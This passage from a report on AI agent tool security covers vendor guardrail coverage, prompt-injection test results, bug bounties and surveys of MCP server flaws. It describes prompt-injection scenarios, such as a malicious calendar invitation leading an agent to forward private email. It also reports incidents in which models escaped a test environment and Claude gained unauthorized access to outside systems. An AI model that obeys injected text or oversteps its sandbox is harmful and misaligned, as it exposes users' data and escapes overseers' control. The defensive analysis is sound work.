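Model Armor is missing from the table because its coverage depends on who runs the calendar. If the calendar were one of Google's supported MCP servers, Model Armor would cover its calls and responses but none of the other four tools. The AgentCore gateway could cover calls to every tool that the company routes through it.

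### Approval by a person

Human approval can cover tools that no classifier supports. Majeed and colleagues found an approval step in only 37.2% of the MCP host applications they studied, and its form varied. 5ire, a desktop assistant, lets the user allow a tool once, always or never. ChatMCP shows a box that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call. NextChat logs the model's request and runs it without asking for approval.

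The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was a log plus a list of enabled servers or tools, with no approval step. In these applications, the user chose which tools to enable, and the model could then call any of them. Another 32.3% had a log, a list and an approval step. But 20.0% had neither a list nor an approval step, so the model could call any connected tool, and 3.5% of applications didn't even keep a log.

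The 37.2% figure may understate how often ordinary users see an approval step, because only 68.7% of the applications were assistants for end users. The rest were mostly tools for developers who build or test AI systems. Even if every application with an approval step were an assistant, only about 54% of assistants would have one.

Majeed and colleagues used a language model to classify the source code, and its labels matched their own 96.5% of the time in a check of 30 applications. They didn't run the code, so they couldn't measure how often users choose "always" for a tool and stop seeing its approval prompt. An application like 5ire counts as having an approval step no matter how often its users do this.

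Approval also matters more than it did when MCP was new. Majeed and colleagues cite M. Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. An email sent by mistake is usually harder to recover from than a mistaken call to a tool that only reads data.

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer marks individual tools as needing approval. The agent pauses before calling one of them, and the application can save its state and resume after someone decides. For remote MCP servers, developers can choose between automatic calls and explicit approval. Approval can therefore cover some tools that the SDK's tool guardrails miss, but only if the developer requires it.

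### What the covered tools have in common

Who owns a tool partly explains whether a vendor's guardrails cover it. Six of Foundry's eight supported tools are Microsoft's own services, and Google's MCP integration covers only Google's servers. But Foundry also supports Azure Functions, which runs customers' code, and OpenAPI, which can connect almost any outside service. Contrary to what ownership would predict, OpenAI's tool guardrails cover the developer's functions but not OpenAI's own hosted tools, and Claude Code's sandbox leaves out file and web tools that Anthropic wrote.

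A shared code path better explains which tools a guardrail covers. The Agents SDK checks whatever goes through its function-tool code, and the Copilot firewall and Claude Code's sandbox cover whatever starts from a shell command. Claude Code's permission rules cover every tool because it applies them at a step that all tool calls share. This explanation is close to true by definition, because a check can only run on what passes through the point where engineers put it, although they still had to choose that point.

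For Claude Code, the choice has a plausible technical reason. A shell command can start any program, so it may be hard to tell from the command's text what it will do, but operating system limits still apply after it starts. Tools such as Read and WebFetch don't start arbitrary programs, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, and are controlled by rules about file paths and web domains instead. This reason doesn't apply to local MCP servers, which are separate programs and can do as much as a shell command.

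The work needed to add support for a tool is harder to judge because vendors don't publish it. Running the checks seems to add little delay. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds, so an agent that makes ten tool calls, with a check on each call and each response, would take one to two seconds longer.

The engineering work needed to cover a new tool depends on the guardrail's design. Foundry's checks need support from each tool, so Microsoft may have to do new work for each one. AWS's sample code checks every tool unless the developer names specific ones, so a sixth tool needs no new code. MCP should make this easier, because it puts calls and responses from every server into one format. Google's integration already screens that format, and OpenAI has extended its guardrails to local MCP servers. The earlier example, in which a guard on a third-party tool cost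 three times as much as one on the vendor's own, may therefore overstate the difference in cost for checks that can read any tool's text.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. When Foundry blocks a tool call, the agent stops working until the user writes again. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a month, and a guardrail checks every call and response and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, the agent would stop needlessly about 20 times a month. A vendor that has tested its classifier on its own search tool but not on thousands of unfamiliar MCP servers might reasonably hesitate to turn it on for all of them, though none of the vendors gives this as its reason.

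The coverage fits none of the earlier models neatly. Clark and Konrad predicted equal guards on every tool or none at all. The permission rules and Bedrock's Converse guardrail fit that prediction, but the sandbox and the firewall don't. The model that adds up ordinary mistakes predicts limits on the shell alone for a coding agent, which probably uses its shell heavily. Such limits don't fit the prediction about dangerous pairs, because an agent that can send email through an MCP server has another way to do serious damage. But each row in these tables describes a single guardrail, while the models describe a company's total effort on each tool.

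### Overlapping layers

A tool that one guardrail misses may still be protected by another, since vendors usually offer several. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. In April 2026, it also added sandboxes for running an agent's work (*The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, 2026). Microsoft lets Foundry customers send MCP traffic through a gateway that can limit how often an agent calls a tool and block particular network addresses. When Claude operates a computer's screen, it works on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox, but it needs permission for each application. Customers can also run Claude Code in a container, which puts all of its tools behind one boundary.

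With these layers added, the five-tool agent is much better protected than any single row of the table suggests. A company using the Agents SDK could require approval for the shell and the calendar connector, run shell commands in a sandbox, and put tool guardrails on the email tool. Counting gaps one guardrail at a time therefore overstates how exposed a well-configured agent is.

However, a second layer helps only if it can stop the same harm. Limiting the number of calls does nothing about a malicious calendar invitation, because the agent needs to read it only once. Requiring approval for the calendar call doesn't help much either, since the user approves a harmless request to read the calendar before anyone has seen the invitation. Requiring approval for the email tool could still stop the agent from forwarding private messages afterwards. If users rejected 80% of such requests, approval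 would stop 80% of the attacks that rely on forwarding an email, even if nothing checked the calendar's response. If users had chosen "always allow" for email, it would stop none of them.

Layers can also replace one another. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, most sandboxed commands run by default without the user's approval, even in a mode where file edits need it. Suppose the sandbox stops 90% of harmful commands and users would reject half of the rest. Then 5% of harmful commands get through with both layers, and 10% with the sandbox alone. Anthropic's argument for removing the prompts is approval fatigue: people who are asked for approval again and again pay less attention to what they are approving. If fatigued users were rejecting almost nothing, removing the prompts reduces safety on the shell only slightly, and users may pay more attention to the remaining prompts for MCP tools, which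 the sandbox doesn't cover.

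## How labs divide testing and bug rewards among tools

Vendors' documentation lists the tools a guardrail covers, but it doesn't show how much work went into protecting each one, and AI labs rarely publish their safety budgets. Some evidence of their effort comes from their published prompt-injection test results, which some labs break down by type of tool, and from the rewards they offer outsiders for reporting flaws.

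### Anthropic's results by tool type

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports tests the company ran before the September release, has the most detailed recent breakdown. Its figures are one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November.

Anthropic separately tested coding, browser use and computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical screen as a person would. Shade, an automated program from the security company Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in the coding and computer-use tests, refining them as it went. For the browser test, professional testers developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on newer models.

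| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, off | Scenarios with a success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
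| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test added a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call.

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. The probes therefore greatly reduce the chance that a single attempt succeeds but barely help against an attacker who can try 200 times. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers don't know the exact setup and risk detection with each attempt.

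The zero in the browser row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent meets, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% per scenario. The scenarios are not a random sample, and the attackers had only ten attempts each and couldn't adapt to the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

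Anthropic also reports results from Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Without safeguards specific to prompt injection, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in "tool use", where the model calls tools directly. Tool use may well include some connectors or MCP servers, but Anthropic gives no separate figure for either. For the five-tool agent, the card therefore has results relevant to the shell and the browser, but none specific to the calendar connector or the volunteer's train timetable.

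### What the other labs publish

OpenAI did almost the reverse. According to a comparison by the technology news site VentureBeat, the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 included a prompt-injection test only for connectors, and the test used known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks.

OpenAI published more figures in August for the three models in its GPT-5.6 family. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in material an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

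An average like this can hide the weakest environment, which is what matters in the weakest-link model. If the average covered five environments equally, 3.77% could mean 3.77% in each, or no successes in four and almost 19% in the fifth.

Most companies that sell agents publish much less than these labs. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents it rated as the most autonomous, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour. Because labs with results for each tool type are unusual, their practices may not be a good guide to those of other companies.

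### The weakest tool type keeps changing

A lab has to know which tool type is weakest before it can direct its effort there. Anthropic's published results conflict on this, even for the same model in the same document. Computer use is the weakest of the three types in Gray Swan's benchmark, where coding is close to perfect. In the tests with Shade, coding is by far the weakest and computer use is close to perfect.

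Which tool is most vulnerable has also changed over time. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which matches 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. By September, attacks succeeded in 2 of 14 computer use scenarios and in almost all coding scenarios. Much of the change in coding probably comes from the attacker, since Gray Swan had trained the new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks.

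The benchmarks themselves also change. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model, after an update that added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A lab that treated its July figure as a fixed property of the model would have underestimated the September rate by more than half.

Fable 5.1 has a classifier that checks for cybersecurity misuse and can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The safeguard against misuse therefore weakened the defence against these attacks, and the weak link was a component that a list of tools wouldn't include. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

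Labs are in a similar position to Böhme and Moore's defender, who has only rough estimates of which attack is cheapest. Given that uncertainty, a lab that doesn't focus its effort on its weakest tool isn't necessarily careless.

### Counting the tests

The number of attack attempts in each test is a crude measure of how Anthropic divides its effort. For a given safeguard setting, its coding tests allow 16,000 attempts, counting both versions of the attacker. The computer-use test allows 2,800 and the browser test 1,100. By this measure, coding gets 80% of the effort.

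But an automated attacker can make more attempts with little effort, while somebody has to build each scenario and a way to check whether an attack worked. The browser has 110 scenarios, coding 40 and computer use 14, so the browser gets two thirds of them. It is hard to say whether attempts or scenarios better reflect spending. Neither count includes a separate test for connectors or MCP servers.

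One plausible reason is that a lab can test its own products more easily. Anthropic sells one coding agent and a few products that use a browser, so a single set of scenarios gives some information relevant to every customer who uses them. Claude's thousands of connectors come mostly from outsiders, and most customers would learn nothing from a test of 40 of them about the ones they had connected. The labs could still test a sample or build imitation connectors, and OpenAI's connector test shows that a lab can report a separate figure for connectors.

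### Bug rewards

A bug bounty is a payment that a company offers to outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened in October 2025, based its rewards partly on the product affected. For flagship products such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini app, it offered up to $20,000 for an attack that makes the AI take harmful actions in a user's account. Bonuses for a novel or unusually good report could raise this to $30,000. Rewards were smaller for products in lower tiers. OpenAI's general security programme based its rewards on severity instead. In March 2025 it raised its top reward, for exceptional critical findings, from $20,000 to $100,000.

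Anthropic has used a bug bounty as a test. The contents page of a June 2026 Anthropic system card lists a "live bug bounty across surfaces" next to the tests for coding, computer use and browser use. The September card has those three tests but no bounty section.

Google's bug reward tiers are the clearest sign that a lab values some AI products more than others, and the top tier contains the best-known ones. This makes sense if a flaw in Gmail could hurt far more people than the same flaw in a small product. But the tiers also draw outside researchers towards products that Google's own staff presumably already watch closely.

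Prices are a weaker guide to spending, though. Suppose a lab pays $20,000 for a flaw in its browser agent and $5,000 for one in its calendar connector. If the browser flaw takes 100 hours to find and the calendar flaw takes 25, both rewards pay $200 an hour. The browser price may then be higher because the browser agent is better defended, even if the lab expects the same damage from either flaw. And if researchers report two browser flaws and 20 calendar flaws in a year, the lab pays $40,000 for the browser flaws and $100,000 for the calendar flaws.

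The absence of a third-party tool from a reward programme is even harder to interpret. A host vendor can invite people to attack its own servers but usually has no right to invite them to attack the calendar company's, so it may leave out the calendar connector for legal reasons even if it is very worried about it. The volunteer who wrote the train timetable tool could invite attacks on it but is unlikely to have $5,000 to offer. A researcher who finds a flaw in how the host vendor's program handles a bad response from that tool has little financial reason to report it unless the vendor pays for such flaws.

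### Whether effort follows weakness or attention

If labs directed their effort at the weakest tool type, computer use should have improved the most after its poor results in February. Anthropic's published figures for it did fall, from 17.8% of attempts to 0.07%, both without added safeguards. But model training helps with every tool at once, and in July Anthropic credited Opus 5 with large gains across coding, computer use and browser use. That looks more like a general improvement than a targeted repair of computer use. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark was still in graphical computer use.

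ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, is a better example of a lab responding to problems with a particular tool. OpenAI launched it in October 2025, and security researchers soon publicly showed that hidden text could manipulate it (Fortune, 2025). In December, OpenAI gave Atlas a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. It did so after its internal tests uncovered a new class of attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

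This fits both readings, because Atlas was weak and was also a new product with a famous name that journalists were writing about. Internal testing prompted the December update, which is some evidence that publicity wasn't the only cause, but OpenAI may have been testing Atlas so hard because of the publicity. Separating the two explanations would require a tool that is easy to attack and that hardly anybody has heard of. The train timetable might be one, but nobody has published a test of it, so outsiders can't tell whether it is weak.

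Incidents can also redirect effort even when they aren't tied to one type of tool. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic began a large-scale review of its existing cybersecurity test records only after that disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems.

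On balance, attention and ease of testing explain the published pattern better than weakness does. Anthropic's separate tests cover kinds of work that its products do, and Google paid most for flaws in its best-known products. Weakness seems to matter mainly after somebody finds it, as with Atlas. This resembles the wait-and-fix strategy, except that a lab's own testers can find the weak link before an attacker does.

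Published tests may be a poor guide to where a lab puts its effort internally. By December 2025, OpenAI had tested Atlas for prompt injection and trained a new model to resist the attacks it found. Four months later, by VentureBeat's count, the GPT-5.5 system card had no separate result for browsers. A reader judging OpenAI's priorities from that card would have concluded that it had worked on connectors and ignored the browser.

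## The security of third-party tools

Outside researchers have scanned tens of thousands of third-party MCP servers. The share they report as insecure ranges from a few percent to 97%, mostly because they sampled different servers and counted different things as flaws.

### Servers without a login

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent each one an opening MCP message, and 7,973 gave a valid response. Of these, 40.6% let anyone use their tools without a login, 29.0% required a fixed key or token, and 30.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access to an account.

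Leaving a server open can be reasonable. A timetable server, for example, may not need a login, because train times are public. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected look up more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database.

A login mainly protects the data behind a server, and does less to protect the agents that call it. If outsiders can only read a timetable, leaving it open does an agent no harm. An open calendar that outsiders can edit is more dangerous, because they could add events that contain prompt injections.

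Servers with a login had problems too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. However, the servers they had to drop from an initial 1,118 included 316 with strict company access controls, so the 119 may be less secure than OAuth servers in general.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In July 2026, Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 MCP servers over four scans and tested 414 of them. Of those, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some used fixed tokens or keys instead. By the same definition, 69.6% of Zhou and colleagues' servers lacked OAuth. Padilla also excluded servers that responded with an authentication error, which raises the percentage. In the third scan, only 106 of the 464 confirmed servers, or 23%, let anyone call their tools without a credential.

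In December, Aleinikov (2026) reported in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. This is higher than Zhou and colleagues' 40.6%, but the share may have risen since May, or the lists of servers may just have been different.

All of these samples miss many servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of the increase probably came from the scanner finding services that were already online, since Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April. Padilla's 640 servers are about 3% of the later count.

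### Servers that disappear

Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. At that rate, about 54 would be left after twelve days and none after twelve weeks. But *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which followed a different set of remote servers for twelve weeks, found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, a drop of less than a third.

A mixture of long-lived and very short-lived servers would explain both results. Padilla suggests that many were previews, automated test runs and programs on developers' laptops. The scans may also have missed some servers, since the third scan found more than three times as many as the second, which ran three days earlier. Padilla rated 41 of the 464 servers as critical risks, and only nine of those disappeared. The most dangerous servers may therefore last longer than the others, though 41 is a small sample.

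Abandoned projects are a separate problem. Guo and colleagues discarded more than half of their marketplace listings under rules that removed empty placeholders, unmodified copies, templates and projects with no changes in the past year. On one marketplace, MCP Market, only 26.4% of server listings passed. A manual check of 500 entries found that the filter was right 93.5% of the time. Yet they report that 21.9% of the surviving servers had been inactive for over a year, so they can't have applied the inactivity rule strictly.

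How many servers count as dead also depends on how hard researchers try to start them. *MCPZoo* (2025) collected 90,146 servers for research and confirmed that 14,206 of them (16%) could run. For a later version of the collection, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to diagnose and repair installation problems, and got more than 37,288 of 64,611 unique servers (58%) running.

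An abandoned server harms nobody if it has no users, but it is a bigger concern if people still use it, because nobody will fix flaws found in it.

### A census of the registry

The most thorough study, by Kraishan, covered all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. The source code was available for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched up to 40 files per project for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness, such as a setting that turns authentication off. It flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one pattern, and 11.1% for a pattern that Kraishan classed as high severity.

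Kraishan checked 294 of these flags by hand, 42 for each type of weakness, to find out how many were real. The share that were real differed greatly by type. Multiplying that share by the share of servers flagged gives a corrected estimate of the share of servers with each weakness.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Flags that were real | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access checks | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
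| Relies on outside code with no fixed version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| May pass unchecked input to a command line | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Has broader permissions than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Forwards the caller's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |

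The scanner did well when a short piece of code was enough to show the problem, but badly when the danger depended on what the program later did with a value. After correction, about 7.6% of servers had a high-severity weakness. Kraishan also checked 120 files the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two, so the corrected figures are probably a little low.

The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in any tool description. Kraishan calculates from this that at most 0.027% of servers have obvious ones. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 projects, so the upper limit should be closer to 0.09%. The scanner could also have missed subtler instructions.

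If each server independently has a 7.6% chance of such a weakness, instead of the 20% assumed earlier, the chance that at least one server has it is 33% with five servers and 55% with ten. With the uncorrected 11.1%, the chances would be 45% and 69%. These figures assume that people pick servers at random. A weakness in the code also doesn't prove that an attacker could use it.

### How far to trust the scanners

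Chen and colleagues tested existing scanners on their much larger collection of servers. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers checked by hand were real, and the scanners often gave conflicting results.

This means that the 96.89% can't serve as an estimate of how many servers are insecure. It doesn't follow that half of the servers are safe, because a server with three alerts, each with an independent 50% chance of being real, has an 88% chance of having at least one real alert.

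In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) runs another scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He warns that most dashboards give a server whose code the scanner never read the same green mark as one it checked and found clean. For this reason, his scanner labels 1,944 servers "insufficient evidence".

*Agent Smith in Action* compared five scanners on the same 100 servers and checked their reports by hand. The paper's own scanner had the highest share of real reports, at 83%, followed by a language model without extra tools (51%), Tencent's scanner (37%) and Semgrep, a general code checker (19%). Cisco's scanner made only two reports, both wrong.

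The scanners also missed many flaws. Counting only flaws within a single tool, the researchers' own scanner found 105 real ones and Tencent's found 70, with only 27 in common. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the two scanners found flaws independently, the 100 servers would have about 105 × 70 / 27 = 272 such flaws, of which the two together found 148. The same calculation with the plain language model gives 435. Independence is a strong assumption, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that a server is safe.

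*Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, shows how much checking can shrink a count of reported flaws. The researchers had an AI agent search more than 19,000 MCP server projects, and it reported 17,558 flaws. A second pass reduced this to just over 15,000. A different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438. The researchers confirmed 93 of those by hand, about 4% of the sample. They did not count a missing login as a flaw, because most MCP servers lack one.

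From this they estimate that about 770 projects, or 4% of 19,000, have exploitable flaws. But the 4% is a share of alerts, and they applied it to projects. Applied to the 15,000 alerts, it gives about 610 flaws, and the number of affected projects should be lower still because some have more than one flaw. The second model may also have thrown out real flaws, which would raise the total.

The strictest count, in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), includes only 24 validated flaws, 14 of them critical. Such a count depends on what people have investigated and reported, so it is weak evidence of how many flaws exist.

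| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Servers in the MCPZoo collection | Servers that scanners rated as risky | 96.89% |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet that allowed testing | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 remote servers | No authentication | 53% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 remote servers on the internet | No authentication | 40.6% |
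| Kraishan | 14,353 registry servers with source code | High-severity weakness, corrected for false alarms | 7.6% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI-generated alerts | Alerts that people confirmed as exploitable | 4% |

Kraishan's corrected figure is the most useful of these for judging third-party tools, because it covers the main public source of servers and accounts for the scanner's errors. But it leaves out private servers and those without public code, and the same person built the scanner and judged its flags.

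### Changes under the same name

A server can also change after somebody has checked it. Suppose the volunteer moves the timetable server to a new web address but keeps its name in the registry. An agent that uses the server would then send its requests to a different machine, and the protocol wouldn't notify anyone.

Kraishan looked for such changes in the 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version, comparing each server's description, software packages and web address between consecutive versions. Kraishan counted a change as silent if the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had changed silently at least once, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host.

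These percentages leave out servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about 17% of servers had changed silently and 1.7% had moved. Most silent changes were to descriptions, and many may have only improved the wording. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine too, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed 19,099 registry servers for 89 days and found that about three quarters of the entries never changed. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description.

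Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had changed their description before, so there was little history to base predictions on. About half of the servers with new descriptions were also recent arrivals with no history at all.

The registry's records also omit the changes that matter most to an agent. Each record contains a description of at most 100 characters and no tool definitions, so a tool could gain the power to delete files without its entry changing. *MCPEvol-Bench* examined the tools themselves and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the servers' latest versions.

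Pinning a server's version doesn't prevent its tools' behaviour from changing. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated the same tool calls over 77 days, in which seven tools drifted from their original behaviour without a change in version number. This can happen when a tool gets its answers from an outside service, which can change while the tool's code stays the same.

In Kraishan's data, servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding that stable servers had. If 8% of stable servers had such a finding, for example, about 20% of the changing servers would. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of a disorganized project. But the comparison doesn't control for a project's size or age, and larger projects may publish more versions and have more code for a scanner to flag.

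### Do popular tools get more care?

In Varian's model, tool authors with a higher benefit-cost ratio want more protection. A popular tool's author presumably has more to lose from a failure, so popular tools should be safer.

Kraishan measured popularity by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. The rank correlation between stars and the number of findings was 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. The time since a project's last update also had almost no relationship with findings, at −0.033. Project age had the strongest correlation, at 0.087, with more findings in older projects, but this is still weak.

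Kraishan then estimated the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. Stars, files and age are on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is roughly a 2.7-fold increase.

| Characteristic | Odds of a high-severity finding multiply by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, per unit | 0.78 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Files of code, per unit | 1.94 | 1.81–2.09 |
| Age, per unit | 1.38 | 1.29–1.48 |
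| Project archived | 1.52 | 1.05–2.21 |
| Updated in the past 180 days | 1.22 | 0.89–1.68 |
| Has a licence | 1.01 | 0.86–1.19 |

Popularity seems to help once size and age are held constant. A server with 1,000 stars has about 0.18 times the odds of one with no stars. But popular servers tend to be larger, and going from 4 files to 40 multiplies the odds by about 4. A server with 1,000 stars and 40 files therefore has 0.73 times the odds of one with no stars and 4 files. The two effects mostly cancel, which helps explain why the simple correlation is close to zero.

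The effect of size may be weak evidence of how careful authors are. If every file had the same small chance of containing a weakness, 2.7 times as many files would mean roughly 2.7 times the odds. The odds are actually 1.94 times as high, so larger projects seem to have fewer findings per file. They are still riskier to connect, because an attacker needs only one weakness.

The protocol's history may explain the link with age. The first version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, points out that older servers may not have kept up with later changes. Kraishan's data fits this explanation. Of the servers that still declared an outdated connection method, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement.

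The lack of a relationship with recent maintenance is less informative because half of the projects had an update within 16 days of the census, which left few neglected projects for comparison.

Kraishan also split the servers into ten equal groups by popularity. High-severity findings were most common in the second-least popular group, at 18.6%, and least common in the most popular group, at 7.5%. The least popular group had a rate of about 10.7%, as implied by its odds compared with the most popular group. Kraishan suggests that servers in the second-least popular group had enough visibility to attract users but not reviewers. But 7,156 servers had no stars, so at least the four least popular groups must consist entirely of servers with none. Popularity therefore can't explain the difference between the two least popular groups.

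A zero correlation is probably not good evidence for the pure weakest-link model, even though the model predicts that everybody makes the same effort however much they have at stake. That prediction applies to authors whose tools protect the same system and who respond to one another. Most authors in the registry have probably never heard of each other, and many of their servers may have no users.

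The measures are also too poor for a zero correlation to refute the idea that authors with more at stake take more care. Stars measure attention rather than the author's gain. A volunteer with 5,000 stars may earn nothing from them, while a company's connector with three stars could serve its largest customers. Of the servers with a high-severity finding, 86% had one for being open to the network, but the author of a popular server for public information might have thought carefully about security and still decided that it didn't need a login.

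False alarms could also hide a real difference. Suppose 8% of unpopular servers and 4% of popular ones have a real flaw. Popular servers are larger, so suppose the scanner raises false alarms on 7% of them and 3% of unpopular ones. It would then flag 11% of each group, even though popular servers were half as likely to have a real flaw.

The 0.78 for stars is weak evidence that authors with more at stake take more care. It is much less useful for deciding which tools to trust, because all six characteristics together explain very little of the difference between servers. Active projects can also have exploitable flaws. Oliveira and Fiser confirmed one in a project with nearly 14,000 recorded events on GitHub.

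## Liability and minimum standards

Third-party authors with more at stake seem to take only slightly more care, so a government or host vendor might want to compel them to take more. It could make an author pay when the agent's protection fails, or set a minimum level of care and penalize anyone who falls below it. Varian showed that the right choice depends on how the authors' efforts combine.

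### Fines when efforts add up

Under total effort, a party left alone works until v₁·P′ = c₁ and ignores what the other party would gain from more effort. Suppose party 1 has the lower cost, and a regulator fines it v₂, the other party's loss, whenever the system fails. Its expected payoff becomes

v₁·P − v₂·(1 − P) − c₁·x₁

Another unit of effort now makes the gain v₁ more likely and the fine v₂ less likely. Party 1 therefore increases its effort until (v₁ + v₂)·P′ = c₁, which is the condition for the social optimum. Lawyers call a party in this position the least-cost avoider.

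Varian's paper has a plus sign before v₂·(1 − P) where there should be a minus sign. With the plus sign, party 1 would collect v₂ when the system failed, and its condition would be (v₁ − v₂)·P′ = c₁. The paper then states the condition that follows from a minus sign, so this is a misprint and doesn't affect the result. The weakest-link derivation has the same misprint.

In the example with a company, a start-up and a volunteer, each values success at 10, and their unit costs are 1, 2 and 5. The fine on the company would be 20, the combined loss of the other two. The company would raise its effort from ln 10 = 2.30 to ln 30 = 3.40, and reliability would rise from 0.90 to the optimal 0.97.

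The regulator could also pass the money on to the other party, as strict liability does. Party 2 would then receive v₂ whether or not the system worked, so it would make no effort. Under total effort this does no harm, because party 2 makes no effort at the optimum anyway. Varian warns that larger payments could give people a reason to seek injury.

### Due care under the weakest link

Under the weakest link, fining the company leaves reliability at 0.50. The company would now prefer an effort of 3.40, but anything above the volunteer's 0.69 has no effect. The company expects to pay 10 in fines for failures it can't prevent, which lowers its payoff from 4.31 to −5.69. Passing the fines on to the volunteer would make things worse, because a volunteer who is compensated for every loss has no reason to make any effort, and the minimum effort falls to zero.

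Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a level of due care, and if the system fails, only a party that fell short of that level pays for the others' losses. The court should set due care at the socially optimal effort x*, where (v₁ + v₂)·P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂.

Suppose party 2 meets this standard. Party 1 has no reason to exceed it, because the minimum would stay at x*. If party 1 does less, its payoff is

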